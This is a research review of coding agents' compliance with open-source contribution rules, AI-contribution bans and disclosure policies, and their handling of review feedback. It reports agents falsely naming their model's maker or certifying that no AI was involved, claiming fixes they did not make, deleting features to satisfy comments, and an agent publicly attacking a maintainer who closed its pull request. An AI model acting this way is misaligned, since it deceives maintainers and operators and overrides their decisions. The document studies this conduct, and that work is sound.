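The benchmark's design affects how far these rates generalize. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, so its rules weigh heavily in every average. All the tasks are bug fixes, and 304 of the 823 rules never applied in any run. An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. In one comparison, a one-line commit with no pull request description triggered six rules and met them all, while a much fuller submission triggered 24 and met 23.

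### Finding the rules and following them

Agents tried to fetch the contribution guidelines in only 28.9% of runs, even when they were given the web address and told to read them. They obtained some of the text in 12.6% of runs, because the harness cut off long pages or the agent mishandled the response. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the guidelines in 76% of runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4%. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that agents that weren't told to read the rules opened rule files in just 3.5% of runs, not counting the AGENTS.md file that the harness always loads.

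Giving agents the rules in a file raised average compliance by 8.75 percentage points, from about 57% to about 66%, which removed only about a fifth of the violations. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 12 to 16 points, depending on the harness, and Kimi K2.5 gained 1 to 5.

Agents opened the file containing the contribution rules in 92% of runs, so most of the remaining violations happened after the agent had opened it. The agent may have failed to recognize that a rule applied, followed it badly or not checked the result, and the compliance rates do not distinguish between these causes. Long lists of rules may add to the difficulty, since an agent fixing one bug in Matplotlib has to pick out the few that matter from the 167 the benchmark includes for that project.

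Gemini 3.7 Flash complied with 54% to 56% of the applicable rules even though it obtained text from the guidelines in at most 1% of runs, so an agent can follow roughly half the rules through general habits alone. When it received the guidelines file, its compliance rose by about 11 percentage points.

An agent can't rely on one habit for every project, because some projects have opposite rules. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. One agent's message for Django began "Fixed #29528 -- Made URLValidator reject invalid characters", which follows Django's rule but would break Flask's. Django's messages also use the past tense and end with a period, while most projects want an imperative verb such as "Add" and no period.

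Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project. Dang and colleagues measured similarity by shared wording, so they will have missed rules that mean the same thing in different words. Still, an agent has to read each project's rules, even if it has already worked on the other eleven projects.

### Extracting rules with their scope and evidence

A better list of rules might help agents that struggle to tell which ones apply. RepoNorm, the tool that He, Zhang and colleagues built, reads a repository before any task begins and records each norm's required behaviour, the files it covers, the condition that triggers it and any exception, along with the evidence for the norm. For example, from the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", it would record the behaviour "use pytest", the test folder as the scope and "when adding new tests" as the condition. Requiring pytest for all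 existing tests would go beyond the evidence.

RepoNorm also infers norms from code. In Jinja, several filters return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. A model first proposes that all filters that reduce a list to one value should do this. The tool then looks for counterexamples and finds that `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, so it narrows the norm to filters that select an item from the list, such as `first`, `last` and `max`. The coding agent receives the accepted norms as text files, arranged by the part of the repository they apply to.

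The researchers tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, using 160 norms they had collected separately. They compared it with giving the agent no added guidance and with using CodeWiki, which generates general documentation for a codebase. The table covers contribution norms, which concern tests, documentation, changelogs, notes in the code, style and type annotations. The last two columns give the share of tasks in which the agent passed every functional test and met every applicable norm.

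| Model | Contribution norms met, no guidance | With CodeWiki | With RepoNorm | Fully successful tasks, no guidance | With RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 35% | 49% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% | 29% | 43% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% | 26% | 33% | 1% | 2% |

Compliance with contribution norms rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative increases of 32% to 45%. Compliance with norms about how the program behaves hardly changed, since agents already met 88% to 96% of them. CodeWiki's documentation did little to improve compliance with contribution norms, so agents evidently benefit more from a list of obligations than from a description of the code.

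Very few tasks were fully successful under any condition. With RepoNorm, the three models fully succeeded on ten, six and two of 121 tasks, and the increases are small enough to be due to chance. One reason for the low success is that RepoNorm fully captured only 35 of the 160 norms and partly captured another 28. Letting an automated reviewer admit more candidates raised the number fully captured to 84, but the share of entirely correct entries fell from 86% to 75%. Agents used about a third more tokens with the norms. Better coverage would probably help, but SWE-CC suggests a limit. Agents there had a much fuller list and still broke about a third of the rules.

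### Whether context files help

Context files often contain contribution rules too. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 70.8% of them cover coding style and other implementation details, and 65.1% cover the development process, such as how to use Git.

Two experiments found that context files had little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that had context files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and increased the cost by up to 19%. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 2%, which could also be chance, and increased the cost by 23%.

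In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed the tests in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. The study was so small that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had introduced bugs or chosen the wrong design, and no fact from a context file would have fixed that.

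Neither experiment measured whether the finished changes followed the projects' rules. A missing changelog entry or a badly worded commit message does not make a test fail, so these results are only weak evidence about compliance.

Both studies show that context files change how agents work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Part of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv also tend to use it. One project in Khatri's study, a compiler called opshin, has a context file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, in a handful of tasks, so it needs further study.

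*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied compliance in real projects by matching 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. A model extracted the instructions and generated a script to check each one, and the scripts for 4,123 instructions passed the researchers' tests. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance was sharply split between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed.

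Some of that split arises because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. The median instruction had three relevant commits. The study also covers few instructions about process, such as "Run the linter", because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran that automatic style check. Build-and-run instructions made up 8.8% of the clear, practical instructions but only 2.9% of those that the researchers judged checkable. In SWE-CC, half of the violations were in the record of the agent's work, so checking only commits may make agents look more compliant than they are.

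Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit a context file to requirements that agents need and cannot find in the README, such as unusual conventions. The SWE-CC results support this, since agents improved most on commit and pull request rules and hardly at all on ordinary style. In the date-parser library, the changelog rule would belong in the context file, but a reminder to write readable Python would add cost for little benefit.

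### Rules that people neglect too

There is some evidence that projects' contribution rules are often incomplete or outdated, which would make agents' violations less troubling if people also ignored the rules. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (Zheng, Zhou and Tan, 2026) cites earlier research in which 52% of projects lacked guidance on at least three of six topics that newcomers need, most often choosing a task and talking to the community. It also cites a study of more than 3,000 GitHub projects, which found that most had, at some time, documentation with outdated references to code.

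Context files may also keep old instructions after a project has changed its practice. In a sample of 100 later commits to such files, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

These defects excuse some violations, and following an outdated instruction can be worse than ignoring it. But gaps in the guidelines cannot explain SWE-CC's results, because the benchmark tests only written rules. Outdated or changing rules might explain a few of the violations, because Dang and colleagues took the rules from the projects' latest documentation, while the tasks start from older versions of the code. An agent that imitated the surrounding code could therefore break a newer rule.

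The scattering of rules across many pages is a better explanation, but agents still broke about a third of all applicable rules when the rules were in a single file, or a quarter if the rules on AI use are left out. Scattering also doesn't explain the 71% of runs in which agents had the guidelines' address and an instruction to read them, but never tried.

Dang and colleagues did not check changes by human contributors, who surely break some of the 823 rules too, so we can't conclude from the 43.1% figure that agents are worse than people. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the violations a maintainer would mind. Some projects enforce their style rules automatically in CI and tolerate violations of others. One likely difference is that a person corrected once about commit messages can remember the correction for the next pull request, while an agent may repeat the mistake in every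 new session unless someone adds the rule to its instructions.

Better contribution guides would help both human contributors and agents. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, ContribAlign, that looks for gaps in a guide, collects evidence from the repository and drafts a revision. It also discards statements that conflict with the current project, such as a reference to a file that no longer exists. Of the conflicts it flagged, 97.3% were real. In a trial on 20 repositories, evaluators preferred its version in 33 of 40 comparisons with the original guide and three alternatives. They judged how complete and useful the documents seemed, so it is still untested whether contributors or agents break fewer rules after reading them.

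## Bans on AI contributions, disclosure rules and steps reserved for people

Many projects have added rules about AI to their contribution guides. Some ban changes written with AI. Others accept them if contributors disclose the use of AI, or if people do certain steps themselves, such as replying to reviewers. Unlike a rule that requires a changelog entry, which only adds to an agent's work, a ban requires the agent not to do work it may be able to do well.

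Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 AI policies in a September 2026 survey. They found 245 by searching the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and took the other 36 from well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. The search found no policy in about 88% of the popular repositories, so the percentages below describe only projects with a written policy.

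| Provision | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussion | 27.8% |

A high level of human involvement means a person has to do something such as review, understand or test the change. Only 15 policies (5.3%) ban AI from every kind of contribution.

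An earlier survey, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), covered 118 policies and found that 22% discouraged AI. That category included projects that discouraged AI without forbidding it, so the lower figure of 14.9% doesn't show that projects have become more lenient. The rules are also new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, maintainers created 84 in 2026 and had revised about half by the time of the survey. An agent therefore has to read the current file, because what its model learned in training is probably out of date.

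Many projects that accept AI-written code still want people to write the discussion comments. DuckDB's maintainers, for example, may hide comments that they believe AI wrote. An agent that answers a reviewer's question breaks such a rule even if the answer is correct.

Projects have conflicting disclosure rules. Apache Kafka asks contributors who used AI to add a line such as "Co-Authored-By" to the commit message. RustPython asks for "Assisted-by" and prohibits "Co-authored-by", while the Requests project requires contributors to remove any co-author line that names a language model. Some agents add a co-author line by default, which satisfies Kafka's rule but breaks the other two.

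### Why maintainers write these rules

In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) read the policies of 67 projects and the discussions around them. They judged that 14 projects mainly try to keep AI contributions out, 40 admit them under special conditions, and 13 apply the same quality standards to all work. They chose projects for having a policy and followed links from one to the next, so these counts don't show how common each approach is.

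Maintainers complain most consistently about the time it takes to review a change. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh write, "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation." A neat change used to be some evidence that its author had taken care, but the maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, describe AI submissions that looked tidy and did none of what they were supposed to. Others object that contributors don't understand the AI-written changes they submit. The maintainers of typescript-eslint don't want review to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance".

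Disclosure rules are partly a response to these problems. Maintainers of GitHub's Spec Kit explain that without disclosure it is harder to decide how much scrutiny a change needs.

Some bans are based on legal concerns rather than code quality. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines AI-generated code because its maintainers consider the code's copyright and licence status unsettled. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes AI-generated code to be "tainted" and requires written approval from the project's core team before anyone commits it.

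The Zig programming language project bans AI contributions because its team reviews pull requests mainly to help new contributors become trusted, productive members of the project, and reviewing a language model's work doesn't do that, even if the code is perfect (Willison, 2026). The blog post *contributor poker and ai*, which sets out Zig's reasoning, describes each review as a bet on a person. Critics had objected that nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a change, but the post replies that this misses the point because the project has plenty of other contributors to bet on.

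A project that banned AI contributions to save review time might eventually lift the ban if agents improve. QEMU and Zig have reasons for their bans that don't depend on how good the agents are, so an agent can't justify ignoring those bans by the quality of its code.

### RepoComplianceBench

SWE-CC, the benchmark that Dang and colleagues built, covers project rules in general. Yang, He and Zhou built a separate test for rules about AI, RepoComplianceBench, which they describe in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They collected 455 rules from 102 communities and chose 106 simple, recently closed issues from 49 repositories. Each issue tests one of four types of rule:

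- **Ban:** the agent complies only if it states that it is declining because the project does not accept AI contributions.
- **Disclosure:** the agent has to name the company behind its model truthfully.
- **Verification:** the agent has to run at least one of the checks that the project requires, even if the check then fails.
- **Reserved step:** the agent has to leave a certain step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.

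The agent received the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It worked in an isolated copy, and a set of commits with a completed pull request description counted as a submission. A program checked the observable facts, and a language model judged the rest, citing evidence from the record of the run.

The researchers ran each agent under up to four conditions. In the first, the agent had only the project's own files to guide it. In the reminder condition, they added one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's policy. In the quotation condition, they added the rule itself. In the feedback condition, they returned to runs from the first condition in which the agent had broken the rule, and sent it one message in the same session that named the rule and asked for a correction.

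The table shows how often each agent complied. The feedback rows combine runs that complied without help and runs that the agent corrected.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ban, reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Ban, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ban, after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
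| Disclosure, no help | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclosure, reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclosure, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclosure, after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verification, no help | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verification, reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| Verification, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Verification, after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
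| Reserved step, no help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reserved step, after feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In tasks where the harness did not load the rule automatically, agents working without help committed 248 violations, 242 of them in runs where the agent never opened the relevant policy file. Agents opened the file in only 12 of 347 runs.

No agent refused banned work without being told about the ban. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no contribution in 19 runs, but each time it had failed to solve the task or had abandoned it, and it never gave the ban as a reason. After feedback that named the ban, the four agents withdrew their work in 13 of 117 runs, seven of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 also refused three times when the rule was quoted in advance, so the claim in the paper's abstract that agents never refused under any condition is slightly too strong.

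Feedback worked much better for disclosure, where the agents corrected 64 of 86 violations. GPT-5.3-Codex improved least because it often named the wrong company, and it signed some of its work as Claude. Some agents ticked a box in the pull request form to confirm that no AI had been involved. The harness has access to the name of the model it is running, so its developers could prevent false names by having it fill in the name automatically.

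Neither the reminder nor the quotation made a clear difference to verification, but feedback led to corrections in 58 of 62 runs. An agent that skips a required test will therefore usually run it when someone points out the omission, even if the same rule in AGENTS.md had no effect.

Most of these percentages come from about 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%. For reserved steps, each agent had only 9 or 10 usable runs, and 0 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate of up to 33.6%. The four models are also older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models that now lead coding tests.

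The simulated submission is a more serious limitation for bans. In real use, an agent can write a change without publishing it, and its operator can decide not to submit it. In the benchmark, an agent that fixed the issue but warned its operator not to open a pull request would apparently fail, because it had produced a contribution instead of declining. The results therefore show that agents almost never refuse to do the work, but they don't show how often agents would submit it to a project that bans AI contributions.

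### Adding a step and holding back

Disclosure and verification rules add a step to the work, but an agent can follow them and still deliver what its operator asked for. When a project bans AI contributions or reserves certain steps for people, the agent has to leave part of the request undone to comply.

*A First Look* suggests that agents don't hold back because their training rewards them for finishing tasks and never for stopping. Nobody has tested this explanation. Reluctance to discard finished work can't be the only cause, because three of the four agents never refused even when the ban was in AGENTS.md before they started.

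Another possible explanation is that the agents put their operator's request above the text in a repository, as their developers may have intended. That fits the quotation results, but it fits the feedback results less well, because there the agent received a new message asking for a correction and usually kept its work. However, the paper describes that message in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking for a withdrawal. If the message only asked for a fix, some agents may have interpreted it as a request to improve the change rather than withdraw it.

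The paper also argues that more capable models are more stubborn, citing the fact that GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 runs and the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent to refuse when the rule was quoted in advance.

### Who has to obey a ban when the operator asked for the work

Suppose the date-parser library bans AI contributions, and an outsider asks an agent to fix `parse_date` and open a pull request. The agent could refuse, warn the outsider about the ban, or do as asked.

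Maintainers disagree about whether to address agents or the people who use them. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell fully autonomous agents to "STOP" and to remove the project from their list of targets. DSPy's maintainers want any agent that reads their policy to have its user submit the contribution instead. The maintainers of Mastodon and CloudNativePG make the human contributor the "sole party responsible".

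The argument for refusing is that the maintainers have to review the change, and the operator has no authority to waive their rule. The operator may never have seen the ban, so the agent may be the only one who can notice it before the pull request arrives. *A First Look* recommends that model developers treat "do not contribute here" as a successful outcome of a task.

Most bans don't require an agent to refuse to write any code. An open-source licence lets people change their own copy of the software, even if the project bans AI contributions. An exception the agent doesn't know about may also apply, such as written approval from NetBSD's core team. If agents let text in a repository override their operators' instructions, anyone who can edit a file there could stop or misdirect them.

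A warning avoids most of these problems. In one sentence, the agent can tell the operator about a rule they may have missed, and the operator can then explain any exception. But the warning protects the maintainers only if the operator reads it before the agent opens the pull request, and some operators will read it and submit the change anyway.

The argument for leaving responsibility with the operator is that the operator chose the project and can answer for the result. Maintainers can ban a person's account, and a person can certify that they have the right to submit the code. If agents were expected to enforce the rules, operators could blame the agent for missing a ban on AI contributions. Under CloudNativePG's policy, "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. However, maintainers can hold the operator to account only after receiving the unwanted pull request.

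If a ban on AI contributions is in the repository, the agent could have found it, so opening a pull request despite it is the agent's failure as well as the operator's. The agent should probably check the policy first and warn the operator of any ban before writing anything. If the operator still wants the change, the agent can make it in the operator's own copy of the repository, but should not open the pull request unless the operator confirms that the maintainers have agreed.

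### Whether disclosure makes a merge less likely

Contributors have some reason to expect that disclosure will count against them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed CI. For refactoring, 146 rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. These differences are upper limits, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently.

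*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that contributors may hide their use of AI or describe it vaguely, depending on what they think a project wants. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers labelled as AI slop.

A field experiment at Delft University of Technology tested how disclosing AI use affects real decisions on pull requests. For *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, Sabău (2026) submitted 90 pull requests to 45 projects, two to each, between January and March 2026. The pull requests addressed issues labelled "good first issue", which maintainers use for tasks suited to newcomers. GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes. Sabău checked each one and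 had the agent run the relevant tests before he submitted it from his own account.

Thirty pull requests went to projects that had files or folders for configuring coding agents, and all 30 pull requests disclosed the use of AI. The other 60 went to projects without such files or folders, and half of those pull requests disclosed the use of AI. No project received both disclosed and undisclosed pull requests. Sabău counted a pull request as unmerged if it had no activity for 30 days.

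| Type of project and pull request | Merged | Closed by a maintainer | No activity for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard project, AI disclosed | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Standard project, AI not disclosed | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Project configured for agents, AI disclosed | 10 | 4 | 16 |

(One table in the thesis lists eight inactive pull requests in the undisclosed group, but that would bring the group to 31.)

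In the standard projects, maintainers merged 60% of the disclosed pull requests and 57% of the undisclosed ones. With 30 in each group, the true effect of disclosure could be anything from a drop of about 22 percentage points to a rise of about 28. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because two pull requests to the same project are not independent. Maintainers who received an undisclosed pull request could also see Sabău's disclosed ones on his public profile. The experiment found no penalty for disclosure, but the results don't rule out a substantial one.

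The reasons for closure do suggest that disclosing AI use hurt some pull requests. Maintainers explicitly closed six disclosed pull requests in standard projects, four of them for reasons related to AI. Two fell under a policy against mainly AI-generated work, one lacked evidence of local testing, and one was passed over for another submission because the maintainer preferred code that AI had not fully generated. In the undisclosed group, maintainers closed two pull requests under a ban on using AI for good first issues, which they had introduced after Sabău submitted the pull requests.

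Another maintainer closed two pull requests with undisclosed AI use because the contributor answered design questions only with new commits. Sabău's procedure passed reviewers' comments to the agent, which could change the code but could not reply in writing. If the AI use had been disclosed, the maintainer might have understood why the questions got no written answers.

Projects configured for agents merged a third of the pull requests, mostly because the others received no further activity. This rate differs significantly from that of the disclosed group in standard projects (p = 0.038) but not from that of the undisclosed group (p = 0.069), and Sabău did not correct for multiple comparisons. The configured projects also handled more pull requests on average, so their reviewers may have been busier. At the least, an AGENTS.md file is not a reliable sign that maintainers want outside contributions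 from agents.

These results give contributors little reason to hide an agent's part in work they have checked, provided the project permits AI. Hiding it is also risky. Deno's maintainers, for instance, don't penalise AI use but reject pull requests they suspect of hiding it. Where a project bans AI, however, a pull request that discloses AI use should be closed, while one that hides it may be merged. A ban without any means of detection therefore puts honest contributors at a disadvantage.

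### The ethical objection to undisclosed submissions

Maintainers spent time on Sabău's undisclosed pull requests without knowing that they were part of a study or that an agent had written the code. People left 135 comments and 100 reviews on those 30 pull requests. The objection to this is stronger for good first issues, because maintainers set them aside to bring new people into a project and often put extra effort into guidance. That effort is largely wasted if the supposed newcomer is an agent.

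Sabău recounts that in early 2026 an agent identified as OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a plotting library. A maintainer closed it because the project had reserved the issue for people, and the agent then called the decision gatekeeping in a blog post.

Sabău defends the design by arguing that every pull request was a genuine attempt to solve an existing issue, that he avoided risky changes and checked the code, and that open-source maintainers expect to review work from strangers. He also points out that not all projects require disclosure, and he reports the results without identifying maintainers.

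These precautions reduce the risk of bad code and protect people's privacy, but they don't answer the objection about consent. Agreeing to review contributions doesn't mean agreeing to take part in an experiment that withholds a fact maintainers may consider important. The lack of a universal disclosure rule also doesn't justify withholding that fact from a project that has its own rule, or from maintainers who assumed that a newcomer had written the change.

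Researchers could instead recruit projects that agree in advance to receive some AI-written pull requests without knowing which ones. METR's maintainers reviewed changes on similar terms. The volunteers would probably look more closely for signs of AI than maintainers normally do, which would make the results somewhat less realistic, but no one would be deceived into reviewing an agent's work.

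## Misreading review feedback

Suppose the agent has added `day_first` to the date parser as the maintainers asked, but has written its own code to split a date at the slashes. A maintainer comments on those lines: "Don't we already have a helper for this?" The library has one, `split_date`. An agent that replies "Yes, `split_date`" and changes nothing has failed to see that the maintainer wants it to use the helper instead of its own code.

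To address a review comment, an agent has to deal with the reviewer's concern or give a good reason not to, and tell the reviewer truthfully what it did. That involves several steps:

- **Identify the concern.** The maintainer doesn't need to be told that the helper exists. They object to a second piece of code that does the same job.
- **Decide whether it calls for a change.** Here it probably does. But if `split_date` rejects dates without a year and `parse_date` has to accept them, the agent should explain this and let the maintainer decide.
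- **Make the change wherever the concern applies.** If the agent wrote the same code in `parse_datetime`, it has to replace both copies.
- **Keep earlier fixes.** Perhaps the maintainer asked in the previous round for a clear error message when the text is empty. If that check is in the code the agent is about to delete, the agent has to move it.
- **Reply accurately.** "Both functions now use `split_date`" has to be true of the code that the agent pushed.

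An agent can go wrong in at least five ways:

| Failure | What the agent does after the comment about the helper |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the comment | It fixes a spelling mistake that someone else pointed out and asks for another review. |
| Fixing only the quoted line | It uses the helper in `parse_date` but leaves the copy in `parse_datetime`. |
| Changing too much | It rewrites `split_date` and every function that calls it. |
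| Agreeing with a mistaken reviewer | The maintainer has forgotten that `split_date` rejects dates without a year. The agent switches to it anyway, and `parse_date` stops accepting "3/4". |
| Claiming a fix it did not make | It replies "Done, now using `split_date`", but the code is the same as before. |

Ignoring a comment is the agent's failure only if the harness delivered the comment.

Reviewers seem to be more direct with agents than with people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the opening comments of review conversations. About 43% of people's comments on human-written code contained a question, compared with 23% of their comments on agent-written code. A third of their comments on agent-written code made a suggestion without asking or criticising anything, compared with 12% for human-written code. Reviewers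 may have learned to give agents plain instructions, or agents' changes may raise fewer questions about intent.

### How well agents use a clear explanation

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, tested what happens when someone tells an agent exactly what it got wrong. Four open-weight models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks, and 188 of the 400 attempts failed. The researchers worked out how to correct each failed patch, then searched the agent's reasoning for false beliefs that had led to the defects. They found at least one such belief in 127 of the failed attempts. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to reject invalid settings and assumed the program would call it, but the program checks only the top-level sections of its configuration, so the method never ran.

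The researchers then returned each agent to the point just before it submitted its patch, corrected one false belief and asked for a revision. The agents fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89%). The two newer models fixed it in all 74 of their cases, and the two older models in 88 of 108. But only 21 of the 182 revisions (11.5%) completed the task, because the patches had other defects or the tests did not cover the behaviour that the agent had fixed. When the researchers corrected all the false beliefs in an attempt at once, the agents completed 22 of the 188 failed tasks.

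A reviewer who explains one problem precisely can therefore expect an agent to fix it, but the change as a whole may still be wrong. Real reviewers will get worse results, because Wang and colleagues already had a working patch when they wrote their corrections, whereas a maintainer often knows only that something looks wrong.

The SWE-Review benchmark scores AI reviewers by how many tasks get solved in a loop of writing, reviewing and revising, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026). A loop can fail because of a poor review or a poor revision, so the score does not show how well agents understand feedback. The experiment with corrected beliefs is better evidence on that question because the feedback was known to be right.

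Another benchmark, c-CRAB (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026, *Code Review Agent Benchmark*), uses comments that people wrote in real reviews. The researchers started with 1,313 comments, kept 595 that raised a concrete problem, and managed to turn 481 of those into tests. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original change and the comment, but not the test. Its revisions passed the tests for 234 of the 481 comments (49%).

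Not all of the other 51% are misreadings. Of the 234 tests remaining in the benchmark, 82% inspect the text of the code instead of running it. In one example, a reviewer asked for a `TextField` because the existing field limited the length of its contents, and the test checks for that word. An agent that removed the limit another way would fail. The filter also discarded requests for clarification, so a question such as "Don't we already have a helper for this?" might never have reached the agent. Zhang and colleagues designed c-CRAB to grade AI reviewers, and used this step only to remove comments that their coding agent could not act on.

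### How far a comment reaches

Even when agents understand what is wrong, they can misjudge how much code to change. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. One defect was a data-storage module that imported code from the web interface, against the project's rules. Claude Code then tried to repair each pull request with no outside help, with comments from GitHub Copilot's code review, or with findings from a commercial checker that gave the problem's location and the repair's goal. The table shows how often the repaired code compiled and kept the feature the pull request had added.

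| Model | No outside help | With Copilot's review | With the checker's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 32% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | not tested | 93% |

Copilot's comments made no significant difference, probably because most were about general code quality and not the project's own rules. Wynter's company makes the checker, which detected all 31 planted defects, so its advantage may be smaller on naturally occurring defects. Its findings were also more explicit than most human comments.

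One pull request shows how an agent can fix only the line quoted in feedback. The pull request added a required argument to a shared function without updating four existing calls to it. The checker reported only one of those calls, and in four of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and left the other three broken. Without the checker, the model fixed all four calls in every run. The feedback made the result worse because the agent treated one example as the full list. The two larger models avoided this by giving the argument a default value, which fixed all the calls at once.

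Agents also changed too much, sometimes by deleting the feature that contained the defect. The deletion satisfies a comment such as "this module must not import web code", but the contributor loses the feature. When the checker reported only its ordinary findings, Haiku removed a feature in 19 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. When it also reported deleted files, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. In six of the nine remaining cases, the checker had reported the deletion but the agent still did not restore the feature.

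There is much less evidence about how agents respond to mistaken reviewers. Five of Wynter's pull requests had no planted defect, and after reading Copilot's comments on them, Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. But without any comments, Haiku made edits in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25, so the comments may not have caused the edits. Some of Copilot's suggestions may also have been worth adopting. A proper test would give agents comments known to be wrong and count how often they object.

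### Keeping track over several rounds

After three rounds of review, an agent may have ten comments to deal with, some settled, some partly settled and some withdrawn. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, the largest recent benchmark of this situation, built from 2,269 merged pull requests with at least two rounds of review. It tests how well models review code, not how well they revise it. In each round, a model receives the current changes and the discussion so far. It has to identify the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reintroduced after an earlier fix.

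Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the seven models. It found 63% of the defects and gave the right status for 80% of those, so its record was accurate for only about half of all the defects. GPT-5.2 found 56% and gave the right status for 71% of them. Most models did worse in later rounds.

In 25% of the cases where models in the study missed a defect, they had lost track of an unresolved defect from an earlier round. In 15%, they mistook a partial fix for a complete one, and in 6.5% they believed the developer's account without checking the code.

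A coding agent that makes the same mistakes while revising would stop too early or undo an earlier fix, but MCR-Bench doesn't show how often that happens. The models it tested had to judge from the text they received, whereas a revising agent can run the code and look up old comments. The pull requests were also discussions between people, and stronger models have come out since the test.

### Review loops and force pushes

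Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, looked for signs of successful collaboration in AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a merge varied with each factor while holding the others constant. The factors included the agent, the size of the change, the number of commits, whether the pull request changed any tests, whether it received a review, and whether anyone force-pushed during the review.

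A force push replaces commits already on a branch, whereas an ordinary push adds new ones after them. If an agent answers the comment about the helper with a new commit, the maintainer can open that commit and see only the correction. After a force push, the maintainer may have to reread the whole change to find what is different, and earlier comments may no longer match the code.

Pull requests with force pushes were less likely to be merged. This doesn't prove that the force pushes put reviewers off. Some projects require contributors to combine their commits or move them onto the latest version of the main code, and both usually involve a force push. A pull request that conflicts with other work is more likely to need one, and the conflict alone may make it less likely to be merged. Still, an agent has little reason to rewrite a branch during a review unless the maintainers ask for it.

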